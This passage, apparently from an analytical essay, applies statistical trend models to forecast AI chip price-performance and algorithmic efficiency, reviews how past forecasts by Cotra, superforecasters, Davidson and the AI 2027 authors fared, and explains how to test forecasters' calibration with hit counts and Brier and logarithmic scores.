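| Technology | Years of data | Yearly fall in log cost | Gain per dollar each year | Volatility *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 0.50 | 1.65× | 0.24 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 37 | 0.45 | 1.57× | 0.38 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 0.58 | 1.79× | 0.32 |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 0.84 | 2.32× | 0.83 |

Technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. Across the 53 technologies, volatility is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log cost. Transistors have a volatility of 0.24, below the 0.40 the formula gives, while DRAM is close to the formula.

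One of the paper's real forecasts can now be checked. In 2013 solar modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, and a fall of 0.10 a year in log cost puts the middle forecast for 2023 at about $0.30. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical cost of $0.26 for that year. The forecast is in 2013 dollars and the outcome is in 2020 dollars, so the true gap is a little larger, but still small compared with the error the model allowed for. This is a single success, for a technology that people were watching because it was already doing well.

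### Forecasting from production instead of time

Forecasters can also tie costs to production. An experience curve, or Wright's law, assumes that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. For transistors the fall was about 44% per doubling, and for DRAM about 38%, according to the estimates of Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*

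They repeated the hindcasts with 51 of the same technologies. The experience curve did only slightly better than the time trend, and mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Even this comparison favored the experience curve, because the researchers gave it the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

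The methods give similar results because production usually grows at a fairly steady rate. Adding it up over the years smooths out most of the remaining variation, so cumulative production also grows at a nearly steady rate. If its logarithm rises by *r* a year and log cost changes by ω for each unit of that rise, log cost changes by ω × *r* a year. For transistors, ω is −0.849 and *r* is 0.582, which gives −0.494, close to the measured drift of −0.498.

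The difference between an experience curve and a time trend matters when production growth is about to change. Suppose an experience curve explains the worked example's doubling every 2.5 years, and cumulative production of AI chips then grows at half its former rate. Log cost falls half as fast, so price-performance improves by a factor of 2 in five years instead of 4, and by a factor of 4 in ten years instead of 16. The time trend is therefore not a neutral choice for a forecaster who expects investment in AI to slow sharply.

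This reasoning holds only if production lowers costs. Lafond and colleagues stress that the data show only a correlation, and that cheaper products may also raise demand and therefore production. They mention other research in which costs kept falling exponentially even though experience did not grow exponentially.

### Ranges for the worked example

If the price-performance of AI chips doubles every 2.5 years, its logarithm rises by 0.277 a year. The rule for volatility then gives *K* = 0.02 + 0.76 × 0.277, or 0.23. The older Epoch AI study covers 2006 to 2021, so *m* is 15.

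A *K* of 0.23 means that in about two years out of three, price-performance grows by between 5% and 66%, around a typical 32%. For the two horizons:

- At five years, τ + τ²/*m* = 5 + 1.67 = 6.67. The standard error is 0.23 × √6.67 = 0.59, and 1.345 times that is 0.80, a factor of 2.2. The 80% range is 4 divided and multiplied by 2.2, or 1.8 to 8.9 times.
- At ten years, τ + τ²/*m* = 10 + 6.67 = 16.67. The standard error is 0.23 × √16.67 = 0.94, and 1.345 times that is 1.26, a factor of 3.5. The 80% range is 4.5 to 57 times.

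Uncertainty about the drift accounts for a quarter of the variance at five years and 40% at ten. These figures assume independent shocks. If the shocks are correlated, with θ at 0.63, the ranges widen to about 1.4 to 11 times at five years and 3 to 87 times at ten.

*K* is the weakest of the three inputs. Only five of the 53 technologies improved by more than 0.12 a year, and the slowest of those five, laser diodes, improved by 0.36. AI chips, at 0.277, fall between the two groups, so the rule interpolates between slow chemicals and fast electronics. If AI chips' progress were as steady relative to its pace as transistors' was, *K* would be 0.13, and the simple 80% ranges would narrow to 2.5 to 6.3 times over five years and 7.7 to 33 times over ten.

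None of this changes the middle of the range. The trend produces gains of exactly 4 times for 2031 and 16 times for 2036, so "at least 4 times" and "at least 16 times" each have about even odds. The forecaster gave them 80% and 60%. Those probabilities would fit lower floors of 2.4 times for 2031 and 12.6 times for 2036. For 90%, the floors drop to 1.8 and 4.5 times, or to 1.4 and 3 times with autocorrelation.

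The forecaster could answer that the trend is faster than a doubling every 2.5 years. An 80% chance of a fourfold gain by 2031 would require a trend of about 54% a year, if volatility rises in line with the pace. A 60% chance of a 16-fold gain by 2036 would require only about 35% a year. No constant trend produces both probabilities, so someone who holds them must expect progress to slow after 2031 or see a risk of a break in the trend that the model leaves out.

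Epoch AI's data support several trends. The price-performance of chips that researchers used for machine learning doubled every 2.07 years, though Epoch AI suspects that part of this came from laboratories choosing better chips. Among the chips with the highest price-performance in each month, it doubled every 2.95 years. That series is closest to the worked example, which compares the best chip on the market at each date. The next table applies the same calculation to each trend, with independent shocks. The last row uses the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025 and sets *m* to 3 because the record is short.

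| Trend | Doubling time | At least 4× in five years | At least 16× in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best chip in each month, 2006–2021 | 2.95 years | 34% | 31% |
| Worked example | 2.5 years | 50% | 50% |
| Machine-learning chips, 2006–2021 | 2.07 years | 65% | 69% |
| Chips sold, 2023–2025 | 1.74 years | About 70% | About 70% |

None of the four trends supports the forecaster's 80% probability for the five-year claim. The two faster trends imply a probability above the forecaster's 60% for the ten-year claim.

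### The wording of a claim and its probability

In this model, whether a ten-year forecast deserves less confidence than a five-year one depends on the forecast's content. The table uses the 2.5-year doubling time.

| Claim | Five years | Ten years | Five years, θ = 0.63 | Ten years, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least doubles | 87% | 98% | 81% | 94% |
| At least quadruples | 50% | 92% | 50% | 86% |
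| At least keeps to the trend (4×, then 16×) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Within a factor of two of the trend | 74% | 53% | 61% | 41% |

A forecast that efficiency will at least double is safer over ten years than over five. The trend gives a 4-fold gain after five years, which is twice that minimum, and a 16-fold gain after ten, which is eight times it. The range of outcomes also widens, but by less than the trend rises. A forecast that the gain will be within a factor of 2 of the trend is riskier over ten years, because the range widens while the permitted error stays the same. That forecast allows a gain of 2 to 8 times at five years and 8 to 32 times at ten.

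A floor that rises with the trend is as likely to be met at ten years as at five. If the forecaster sets a rising floor somewhat below the trend, the ten-year version can be more likely, because the safety margin grows in proportion to the horizon while the effect of future shocks grows more slowly. "Many times better within ten years" can therefore be a safer claim than "several times better within five", depending on what numbers "many" and "several" stand for.

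### Comparing the widths of two ranges

The formula also gives a quick test of forecasts that include ranges for both dates. On a log scale, the ten-year range should be about 1.4 to 2 times as wide as the five-year one. The ratio is √2 when the forecaster knows the drift exactly and only future shocks matter, and close to 2 when almost all the uncertainty is about the drift. With *m* at 15, it is 1.58.

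If the top of the five-year range is 5 times the bottom, the top of the ten-year range should be roughly 10 to 25 times its bottom. A forecaster who predicts a gain of 2 to 8 times by 2031 and 8 to 32 times by 2036 fails this test, because the top of each range is 4 times the bottom. Equally wide ranges would be right only if nothing unpredictable could happen after 2031 and the forecaster had no doubt about the rate of improvement.

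A ratio above 2 can be reasonable, but it needs a justification, such as a physical limit that chipmakers may reach in the early 2030s. The test also doesn't check whether the five-year range is wide enough, so two ranges that are both far too narrow can pass it.

### Adding software

Many forecasts combine improvements in hardware and algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year for five years, it rises 243-fold. That annual rate is close to what Gundlach and colleagues inferred for the cost of running models. If hardware price-performance also rises 4-fold, a dollar buys 972 times as much effective compute.

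A threefold yearly gain is a rise of 1.10 in log efficiency, and the rule for volatility then gives a *K* of 0.855. Keeping *m* at 15 is generous, since the language-model studies cover about a decade at most. If hardware and software shocks are independent, their variances add, and the 80% ranges come out roughly as follows:

| Measure | Five-year trend | Five-year range | Ten-year trend | Ten-year range |
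|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 4× | 1.8–8.9× | 16× | 4.5–57× |
| Software | 243× | 12–4,700× | 59,000× | 540–6.5 million× |
| Both | 972× | 45–21,000× | 945,000× | 7,300–122 million× |

Software accounts for 93% of the combined variance. At five years, the combined range extends a factor of about 22 either side of the trend. Perfect knowledge of future hardware would reduce that factor only to about 19, while perfect knowledge of future software would reduce it to 2.2. Someone forecasting effective compute can therefore narrow the range much more by studying software than by studying chip prices.

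Hardware and software shocks may not be independent, because a slowdown in chip progress could also slow the software gains that depend on scale. If the shocks were perfectly correlated, the five-year range would extend a factor of about 43 above and below the central forecast.

These software ranges are illustrations, not forecasts. A drift of 1.10 is faster than that of any of the 53 technologies, and only DNA sequencing, with 13 years of data, comes close. The calculation also ignores the wide disagreement among published estimates of the past rate.

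### Where the model fails

A short record can make the range too wide to be useful. According to Epoch AI, chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. With those two yearly changes, the method gives a five-year trend of 8.5 times and an 80% range of 0.15 to 465 times. Nobody believes that AI chips have a serious chance of giving six times less performance per dollar by 2031. The forecaster has to add information from older chips or other technologies, and the forecast then depends on how similar those are to current AI chips. Farmer and Lafond avoided using fewer than four changes, because with three the *t* distribution already has an infinite variance.

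Changes in what the series measures can look like progress or hide it. Farmer and Lafond's data include television sets, which became much better as well as cheaper, but they could not correct for the improvement in quality. AI chip prices have a similar problem. In Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, Nvidia's GB300 gives 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much. But Epoch AI uses the market price for Nvidia's chip and Google's own procurement cost for the TPU. If the best chip in the 2026 baseline is priced at its owner's cost and the best chip of 2031 at a market price, the measured gain could be too small by a factor of 2 or more, which is about as much error as the simple 80% range allows for all causes together.

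Structural breaks, in which the drift itself changes, are the most serious problem. Farmer and Lafond did not model them, but their data contain several, so the hindcast errors include the effect of breaks as common and as large as those. Ranges based on these errors can still be too narrow, as they would have been for computer processor clock speeds. With *m* at 15 and a volatility of 0.20, which the rule gives for the pace forecast in the 2001 roadmap, the lower end of the 80% range would have been 2.8 GHz for 2006 and 4.1 GHz for 2010. The actual speed of about 3 GHz was just inside the first range and well below the second. After growth stopped, the error increased every year, faster than the range widened.

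A trend can also slow gradually, when one part of a cost falls and another does not. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, while the remaining construction and equipment costs have not fallen. They expect the total cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. In solar power, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year, so they see no such floor.

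The worked example avoids this problem because it counts only the chip's purchase price, but a forecast of the full cost of computation would have to account for it. Suppose, for illustration, that chips make up 80% of the cost of a unit of computation and become 4 times cheaper in five years and 16 times cheaper in ten, while the other 20% never falls. The total would become only 2.5 times cheaper in five years and 4 times cheaper in ten, and it could never become more than 5 times cheaper. The shortfall is modest at five years and severe at ten, and a trend fitted to the early years would give little sign of the later slowdown.

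The evidence on whether trend forecasts lean too high or too low is mixed. In the hindcasts, progress at long horizons was slightly slower than predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 comparison for six energy technologies in which costs tended to fall faster than either experts or models predicted. This evidence gives no good reason to shift the middle of a ten-year range in either direction.

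## What became of published forecasts of AI efficiency

Forecasts of AI efficiency made from 2020 to 2023 were mostly too low, and the errors were much larger for software than for hardware. Later forecasters had better measurements and have been more accurate so far, though few of their forecasts have reached their target dates.

### Computation per dollar

In *Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra forecast that a dollar would buy 4.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025. Two years after making this forecast, she raised it to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, 9.5 times as much. Hadshar quotes her reasons. She had based the first figure on Nvidia's V100 chip, rented at about $1 an hour. Its successor, the A100, gave two to three times as much computation per dollar. Discounts for large companies contributed another factor of 2 to 3, and raising utilisation from a third to a half contributed a factor of 1.5.

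The three corrections multiply to a factor of between 6 and 13.5. All of them concern what a dollar already bought in 2022, not how fast that amount would grow. Cotra used a doubling time of 2.5 years for the years after 2025. At that rate the amount grows only fourfold in five years, so her starting point was off by more than five years' growth. Forecasting a multiple of a measured baseline, as the worked example does, avoids this kind of error.

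Cotra had warned readers that she considered her hardware prices the estimates in the report most likely to be "knowably mistaken", because she had neither read the chip industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed hardware experts.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, included a similar question. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Just over 30 of them answered each question about AI costs and efficiency. Their median forecast for the end of 2024 works out to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, with a 90% range of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸.

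The H100 provides a rough check on all three forecasts if each is judged by its own definition. The rental prices below range from $2.00 to $2.80 an hour, which covers the contract and composite prices of late 2025.

| Forecast | Definition | Forecast, FLOP per dollar | H100 by that definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra in 2020, for 2025 | Ordinary rent, a third of peak speed | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | 4.2–5.9 × 10¹⁷ |
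| Cotra in 2022, for 2025 | A half to a third of that rent, half of peak speed | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3–2.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Superforecasters in 2022, for 2024 | Retail price, full speed for four years | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ (16-bit), 2.8 × 10¹⁷ (full 32-bit) |

By this check, Cotra's original forecast was nearly right and her revision was 1.4 to 3 times too high. But Nvidia's GB300, which was on the market by late 2025, has 2.3 times the H100's price-performance. Measured against the GB300 instead, the original forecast was at least 2.4 times too low and the revision was about right. Converting the prices to 2020 or 2021 dollars would raise the measured price-performance by at most a quarter.

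If the H100 is the benchmark, the accuracy of the superforecasters' prediction depends on numerical precision. The chip's FLOP per dollar is nearly three times the top of their range in 16-bit arithmetic, but just below the bottom in full 32-bit arithmetic. However, the question asked for the lowest price of a given speed, and consumer graphics cards provide far more 32-bit computation per dollar than an H100, so the forecast was probably too low under either precision. The comparison is approximate because converting the price of a speed into FLOP per dollar requires assuming how long the chip runs.

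Hadshar judged the forecasts more harshly in July 2023, before either forecast date had arrived. Epoch AI's estimate of computation per dollar was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range. Hadshar thought Cotra's revised figure was also inaccurate, but certain to end up closer than the superforecasters'. Calculated from peak speed and purchase price, as is usual for Epoch AI, the H100's figure of 4.2 × 10¹⁸ is above both forecasts.

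Some of the superforecasters' error came from bad data about the present. On one team, five of the eight forecasters used faulty figures. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article that the question cited, and even the updated version left out data-centre chips such as the H100. The team concluded that the difference in data fully explained the wide spread in forecasts for 2024, which should have been simple extrapolations of current prices.

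### The forecast pace of hardware progress

Cotra forecast a doubling time of 2.5 years, the same as in the worked example. She weighed a recent slowdown to one doubling about every 3.5 years against an older, faster trend that had lasted through several kinds of hardware. The A100 also suggested a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years. She expected chips designed for AI to add a one-time gain of about sixfold over the following five to ten years, with a factor of 3 from moving data less and a factor of 2 from using 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic. The gain from 8-bit arithmetic has already happened, since the H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

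*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that a 2.5-year doubling time was too optimistic for the next 50 years. The superforecasters also expected slower progress. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that price-performance doubles every 4.1 years, with a range of 2.6 to 7.5 years. At the median pace, it would improve by a factor of 2.3 in five years and 5.4 in ten. At the fastest pace in their range, the factors would be 3.8 and 14, which are still below the invented forecaster's two thresholds.

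The teams gave many reasons for expecting slow progress, including physical limits, a war over Taiwan and weak demand for more efficient chips. Demand has instead been so strong that rents for existing chips rose in early 2026. Price-performance also grew 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, faster than Cotra or the superforecasters expected. But progress could still slow in the 2030s, so three years of fast growth cannot settle a disagreement about the average pace up to 2050.

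### How Cotra arrived at a slow pace for software

For software, Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. They also included data on mixed integer programming, where solving times on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months. A colleague's summary of Grace's earlier work suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

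She then lengthened these times because she expected slower progress towards AI that could transform the economy. Astral Codex Ten reproduces her reasoning. The studies covered narrow tasks with clear scores, which many researchers could work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could measure and improve the efficiency of training one. Such a model might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her final halving times ranged from 2 to 3.5 years. Hadshar estimates that she lengthened the original figures by a factor of about 1.7.

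Cotra also capped the total gain by 2100 at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold, depending on the biological comparison. If software improves threefold a year, it reaches the 100-fold cap in just over four years and the 100,000-fold cap in ten and a half.

The table compares her range with the two rates that Astral Codex Ten contrasts, 30% and 200% a year.

| Basis | Halving time | Gain in five years | Gain in ten years |
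|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, slowest | 3.5 years | 2.7× | 7.2× |
| Cotra, as summarised (30% a year) | 2.6 years | 3.7× | 14× |
| Cotra, fastest | 2 years | 5.7× | 32× |
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 13× | 180× |
| Later data, as summarised (200% a year) | 7.6 months | 243× | 59,000× |

Over five years, Cotra's assumption gives about a 4-fold gain and the later data give a 243-fold gain, which is 65 times as large. Hernandez and Brown's rate, without Cotra's adjustment, would have given a 13-fold gain, so her adjustment accounts for a factor of about 3.6. The remaining factor of 18 is the difference between Hernandez and Brown's rate and the later one.

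The direction of the error is more certain than its size, because even the low end of the MIT experiments' range is a 16-fold gain in five years, well above 4-fold.

Astral Codex Ten attributes the gap to the difficulty of the task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found the simplest improvements, while the most capable models still had plenty of room to improve. Another explanation, suggested by the MIT experiments, is that some savings grow with scale, so a small image classifier would show little of them. Under either explanation, Cotra adjusted in the wrong direction, because she expected progress to be slower on a broad, hard goal than on a narrow benchmark, and so far it has been faster.

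Newer evidence appeared soon after her report. In the comments on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), a reader asked whether she still assumed that software efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, when more recent data suggested it doubled every year. Yearly doubling would have raised the five-year gain from 4-fold to 32-fold. Another reader replied that Hernandez and Brown's study seemed to be the only source, and partly agreed with Cotra's reasons for caution.

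### The tournament's question about image classifiers

The tournament asked how much more efficiently developers would be able to train an image classifier to AlexNet's level by the end of 2024 and of 2030. Most members of one team extended the trend of efficiency doubling every 16 months. Another team started from the 44-fold gain made over the seven years to 2019 and calculated that the same pace would multiply it by 8.7 in four more years and by 222 in ten. Counting from 2020, they got totals of 382-fold for 2024 and 9,768-fold for 2030.

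Others expected a slowdown, arguing that such fast growth rarely lasts, that researchers cared more about accuracy than efficiency, and that training a good classifier might require some minimum amount of computation. The superforecasters' medians for the two dates imply a halving time of 1.6 years, or a gain of about 9-fold in five years. This is closer to the later measurements than Cotra's figure is, but the two forecasts are hard to compare because the superforecasters forecast a narrow task, while Cotra deliberately assumed slower progress to allow for a broad one.

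Hadshar also compared the tournament's answers with the inputs to a 2023 Epoch AI model. The superforecasters' 90% range for software progress was 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, while Epoch AI's 80% range was 0.21 to 0.65. These ranges do not overlap. Over five years, the first gives gains of 2.8 to 10 times and the second gives 11 to 1,800 times. Experts in the tournament gave a range of 0.15 to 0.23, which slightly overlaps Epoch AI's. Epoch AI could use research from after the tournament, and its range covers language models as well as image classifiers.

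No result for the end of 2024 appears to have been published. One team noticed a likely reason in 2022, when OpenAI's public page for tracking these gains had received no submissions. Another team complained that the reference table contained only a few data points and was rarely updated. Developers had moved on to larger models and other tests, and had little reason to keep measuring how much compute they needed to match a classifier from 2012. A forecast of software efficiency for 2036 could easily have the same problem unless someone commits to running the test.

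### The report card on Davidson's model

In 2023 Tom Davidson published an extended version of Cotra's model in which AI speeds up its own development. Astral Codex Ten took its comparison of forecast and measured rates from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which appears to be that report card, puts growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year, against about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original, whereas Astral Codex Ten gives 10.7 and 3.6.

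Compounded over five years, the first pair of rates makes Davidson's forecast about 2,500 times too low, and the second about 230 times too low. Everyone agrees that growth was faster than the model assumed, but two accounts of the same model differ elevenfold on how large the error was.

In the original model, research inputs to software, such as staff and computing, grow 18% a year, plus population growth. Each doubling of these inputs brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so efficiency grows by a factor of about 1.18^1.25, or 23% a year. To reproduce Epoch AI's threefold annual gain, the update keeps the 1.25 and raises the growth of inputs to 140% a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. Inputs cannot more than double every year for long, and in the update's scenarios software progress slows from 2025 onwards.

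The report card also shows how much of the error in Davidson's date came from these growth rates. The original model predicted that AI could automate the whole economy by about 2040. Replacing the model's growth rates for both physical computation and software with Epoch AI's moves that date only to late 2034.

The rest of the shift comes from a 5,000-fold cut in the computation assumed necessary for full automation, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. This cut rests on a judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The cut alone moves the date to 2032, and the two changes together move it to late 2028. Averaging over faster and slower scenarios gives about 2030. The update describes the new growth rates as uncontroversial and the lower computation requirement as debatable.

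Astral Codex Ten attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers alone, and says that correcting only the software rate would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. The report card does not support this for Davidson's model, where the new growth rates account for only about half of the change. Better efficiency forecasts would have improved the date a great deal but still left it several years later than most forecasters now expect.

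### Forecasts with later dates

In *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu estimated when graphics chips will reach their physical limits. They fitted a model to 1,948 chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the progress. They predicted that if transistors cannot become much smaller than a silicon atom, current types of chip will stop improving between about 2027 and 2035, at a peak of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

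It is too early to say whether they were right. The H100's 67 teraFLOPS in full 32-bit arithmetic is two-thirds of the lower limit and about a fifteenth of the upper one. Even if they are right, the worked example's forecast could still come true, because their limit applies to the speed of one chip. The worked example counts 16-bit operations per dollar, which can keep rising if chips become cheaper or devote more of their area to 16-bit arithmetic.

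Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that algorithmic efficiency would keep improving by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year, or about 100-fold in four years, and that physical computation would grow at a similar pace. He mostly extended rates that Epoch AI and others had already measured, and his figure for algorithmic efficiency is still compatible with nearly every estimate made since. But Epoch AI's 80% range for the present rate runs from 2 to 50 times a year, so almost any forecast would fit within it. He also treated some improvements separately, such as giving models tools and more time to reason, while newer estimates include part of those gains, so a later study that reports tenfold annual progress would not necessarily show that he was too cautious.

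In *Three Observations* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. His example was a 150-fold drop in the price per token from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. Over about 15 months, that would be a 55-fold drop per year, much faster than the tenfold rate he gave as the general trend.

Estimates by Roodman and Bye and by Gundlach and colleagues put the yearly fall in price at about 5- to 13-fold, which broadly supports the claim. The claim would be less reliable as a five-year forecast, because price falls slow as a capability ages. Over five years, a capability would become 100,000 times cheaper at tenfold a year, but only about 2,300 times cheaper at the 4.7-fold rate for two-year-old capabilities.

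*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about how AI could rapidly surpass human abilities, came with a separate compute forecast. The forecast assumed that each year chips would become about 1.35 times as efficient and their number would grow about 1.65 times, so total computing capacity would grow about 2.2-fold. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project checked its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that progress on all the quantitative measures combined was about 65% as fast as predicted, but that growth in computation was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the size of the largest training run. Li's later figure for growth in raw computing capacity, 2.6-fold in a year, is slightly faster than the forecast.

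Total capacity does not directly test the chip-efficiency assumption, because companies can also expand by buying more chips. If chip production grew by more than 1.65-fold, total capacity could match the forecast even if chips improved by less than 1.35-fold.

The scenario's most important assumption about software was that AI would speed up AI research. It assumed that by the end of 2026, AI software research would run 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI help. If algorithmic efficiency would otherwise triple each year, that speed-up would make it grow by a factor of 3^1.9, or about 8, each year. The AI Futures Project judged this part behind schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario came out. By November 2026, however, the group estimated that AI was speeding up research at one laboratory, so the gap may have narrowed.

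### The argument over Cotra's error

Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra's method was sound but that one badly estimated number ruined the result. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, and effective compute proved a useful measure of progress. On this view, other forecasters should keep the method and put more work into the inputs that matter most. Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist had pointed out that her forecast of that progress rested on a single study of image classifiers.

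Two years after Cotra's report, Marius Hobbhahn argued that its model was overconfident because it used single values for hardware and software progress rather than distributions that change over time. Astral Codex Ten agrees that distributions might have shown how much the forecast depended on the software rate. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the middle of current expectations.

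But a distribution only helps if it is wide enough. If Cotra had used the full range in her sources, with halving times from 13 to 36 months, she would have forecast a five-year gain of between 3 and 25 times, still far below 243. To include the later rate, she would have needed to allow for software progress nearly twice as fast as anything in her evidence. The historical data on other technologies could have justified a range that wide, since fast-improving technologies also have large forecast errors.

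A commenter on Astral Codex Ten proposed a less flattering explanation, that social pressure may have largely settled Cotra's conclusion in advance. On this view, if she had started with a faster software rate, she would have changed other inputs until the date again looked reasonable. The commenter was suggesting ordinary motivated reasoning, not deliberate deception, and noted that Cotra later moved her date in the same direction as general opinion and attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion rather than to events. The commenter also acknowledged that she revised her date before ChatGPT came out and before the largest shift in opinion, which weakens the argument.

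The reply, evidently from the blog's author, Scott Alexander, was that Cotra had little freedom to choose the software rate because only one suitable study existed, and that her date would have been much too late even if she had raised the study's rate instead of lowering it. The arithmetic mostly supports him, since she would have had to cut the study's halving time of 16 months by more than half to reach a threefold annual gain.

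The reader answered that other parts of the model left room for choice. Cotra's 2022 update listed about five changes that made her date earlier, and none of them simply raised the software rate. A reasonable person could therefore have used the same model in 2020 and got an earlier date. The reader conceded that the social-pressure explanation is worryingly hard to disprove. Another commenter warned that adjusting forecasts for the forecasters' supposed motives is easy to justify and often misleading.

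Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of Cotra's approach, argued more broadly in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that Open Philanthropy, the funder Cotra worked for, had reached its late dates by invalid reasoning and promoted them over better-founded views. He asked people who knew the organisation to correct him if he was wrong.

Several replies disputed that late dates were the norm in those circles. One described a 2017 exercise where researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote down when they expected human-level AI, without seeing each other's answers. The eight median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle one was 2034. If Cotra's colleagues and advisers held similar views, pressure to agree with them would have pushed her towards an earlier date than she published. But Yudkowsky was asking which views controlled funding, and a private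 exercise at another institution is weak evidence about that.

Another reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* compared Cotra with outsiders. In 2020 she expected someone to spend $1 billion on computation for a single training run by 2025. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. According to the reply, the simplest explanation is that nearly everyone underestimated AI in the 2020s and Cotra did so less than most. Yudkowsky suggested that the funder might have signalled which kind of disagreement it wanted to hear. The superforecasters' errors with hardware prices are a reason to doubt this, because they came from an outdated web page rather than the funder's signals.

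Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, recalls replacing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet with ones he found more plausible before ChatGPT came out. His middle estimate was around 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same model can give either 2030 or 2050, its users may be choosing inputs that produce a date they already believe. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his mind, though he accepted that people tend to fit models to their intuitions.

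Cotra has kept moving her forecasts earlier. She told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that AI will probably outperform the best human experts at any remote computer work by the early 2030s. A few weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she wrote that her January forecasts of AI's programming ability already looked much too conservative.

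## Testing whether stated confidence was justified

A forecast can be wrong without the forecaster having been overconfident. If price-performance has only tripled by the end of 2031, the invented forecaster will have been wrong about something they gave an 80% probability, but a well-calibrated forecaster should be wrong about one in five such forecasts. Testing the stated confidence requires more forecasts from the same person. Suppose that in December 2026 the forecaster also publishes ten 80% ranges for 2031, covering various measures of AI chips, software and prices, and an assessor checks them in January 2032.

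### Counting hits

The simplest test is to calculate the share of ranges that contain the outcome. Statisticians call this share the coverage, and for 80% ranges it should settle near 80% as more outcomes become known.

Suppose five of the ten ranges contain the outcome. If each really had an 80% chance and the outcomes were independent, the probability of exactly *k* hits would be

C(10, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(10−*k*)

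where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* forecasts out of ten. Adding this up for every *k* from 0 to 5 gives 3.3%, so a calibrated forecaster would do this badly about once in 30 attempts.

That 3.3% is not the probability that the forecaster was calibrated, because that probability also depends on how common overconfidence is. Five hits in ten are about nine times as likely if each range has a 50% chance of containing the outcome as if each has an 80% chance. An assessor who already suspected that the ranges were too narrow should now be fairly sure of it.

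A good hit count is weaker evidence of calibration than a bad one is of overconfidence. If a forecaster's "80%" ranges each have only a 60% chance of containing the outcome, eight or more out of ten will still contain it 17% of the time. Detecting this overconfidence requires roughly 30 independent ranges, if the test is to catch it four times out of five and wrongly suspect a calibrated forecaster only about one time in twenty. If the real chance is 70%, the test requires about 110 ranges, which would take 11 years to collect at ten a year.

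The assessor should also note whether the outcomes missed above or below the ranges. An 80% range normally leaves a 10% chance of an outcome above its top, so five or more out of ten would land there only 0.2% of the time. If all five misses were above the top, that would be much more surprising than five scattered misses, and the forecaster would need to raise the ranges as well as widen them.

Coverage alone is easy to manipulate. A forecaster could achieve exactly 80% coverage with useless forecasts by publishing eight ranges that run from zero to a billion and two that are sure to miss.

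### Scoring probabilities

For a yes-or-no forecast such as "at least 4 times by the end of 2031", the Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both, and the assessor averages them over many forecasts.

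| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

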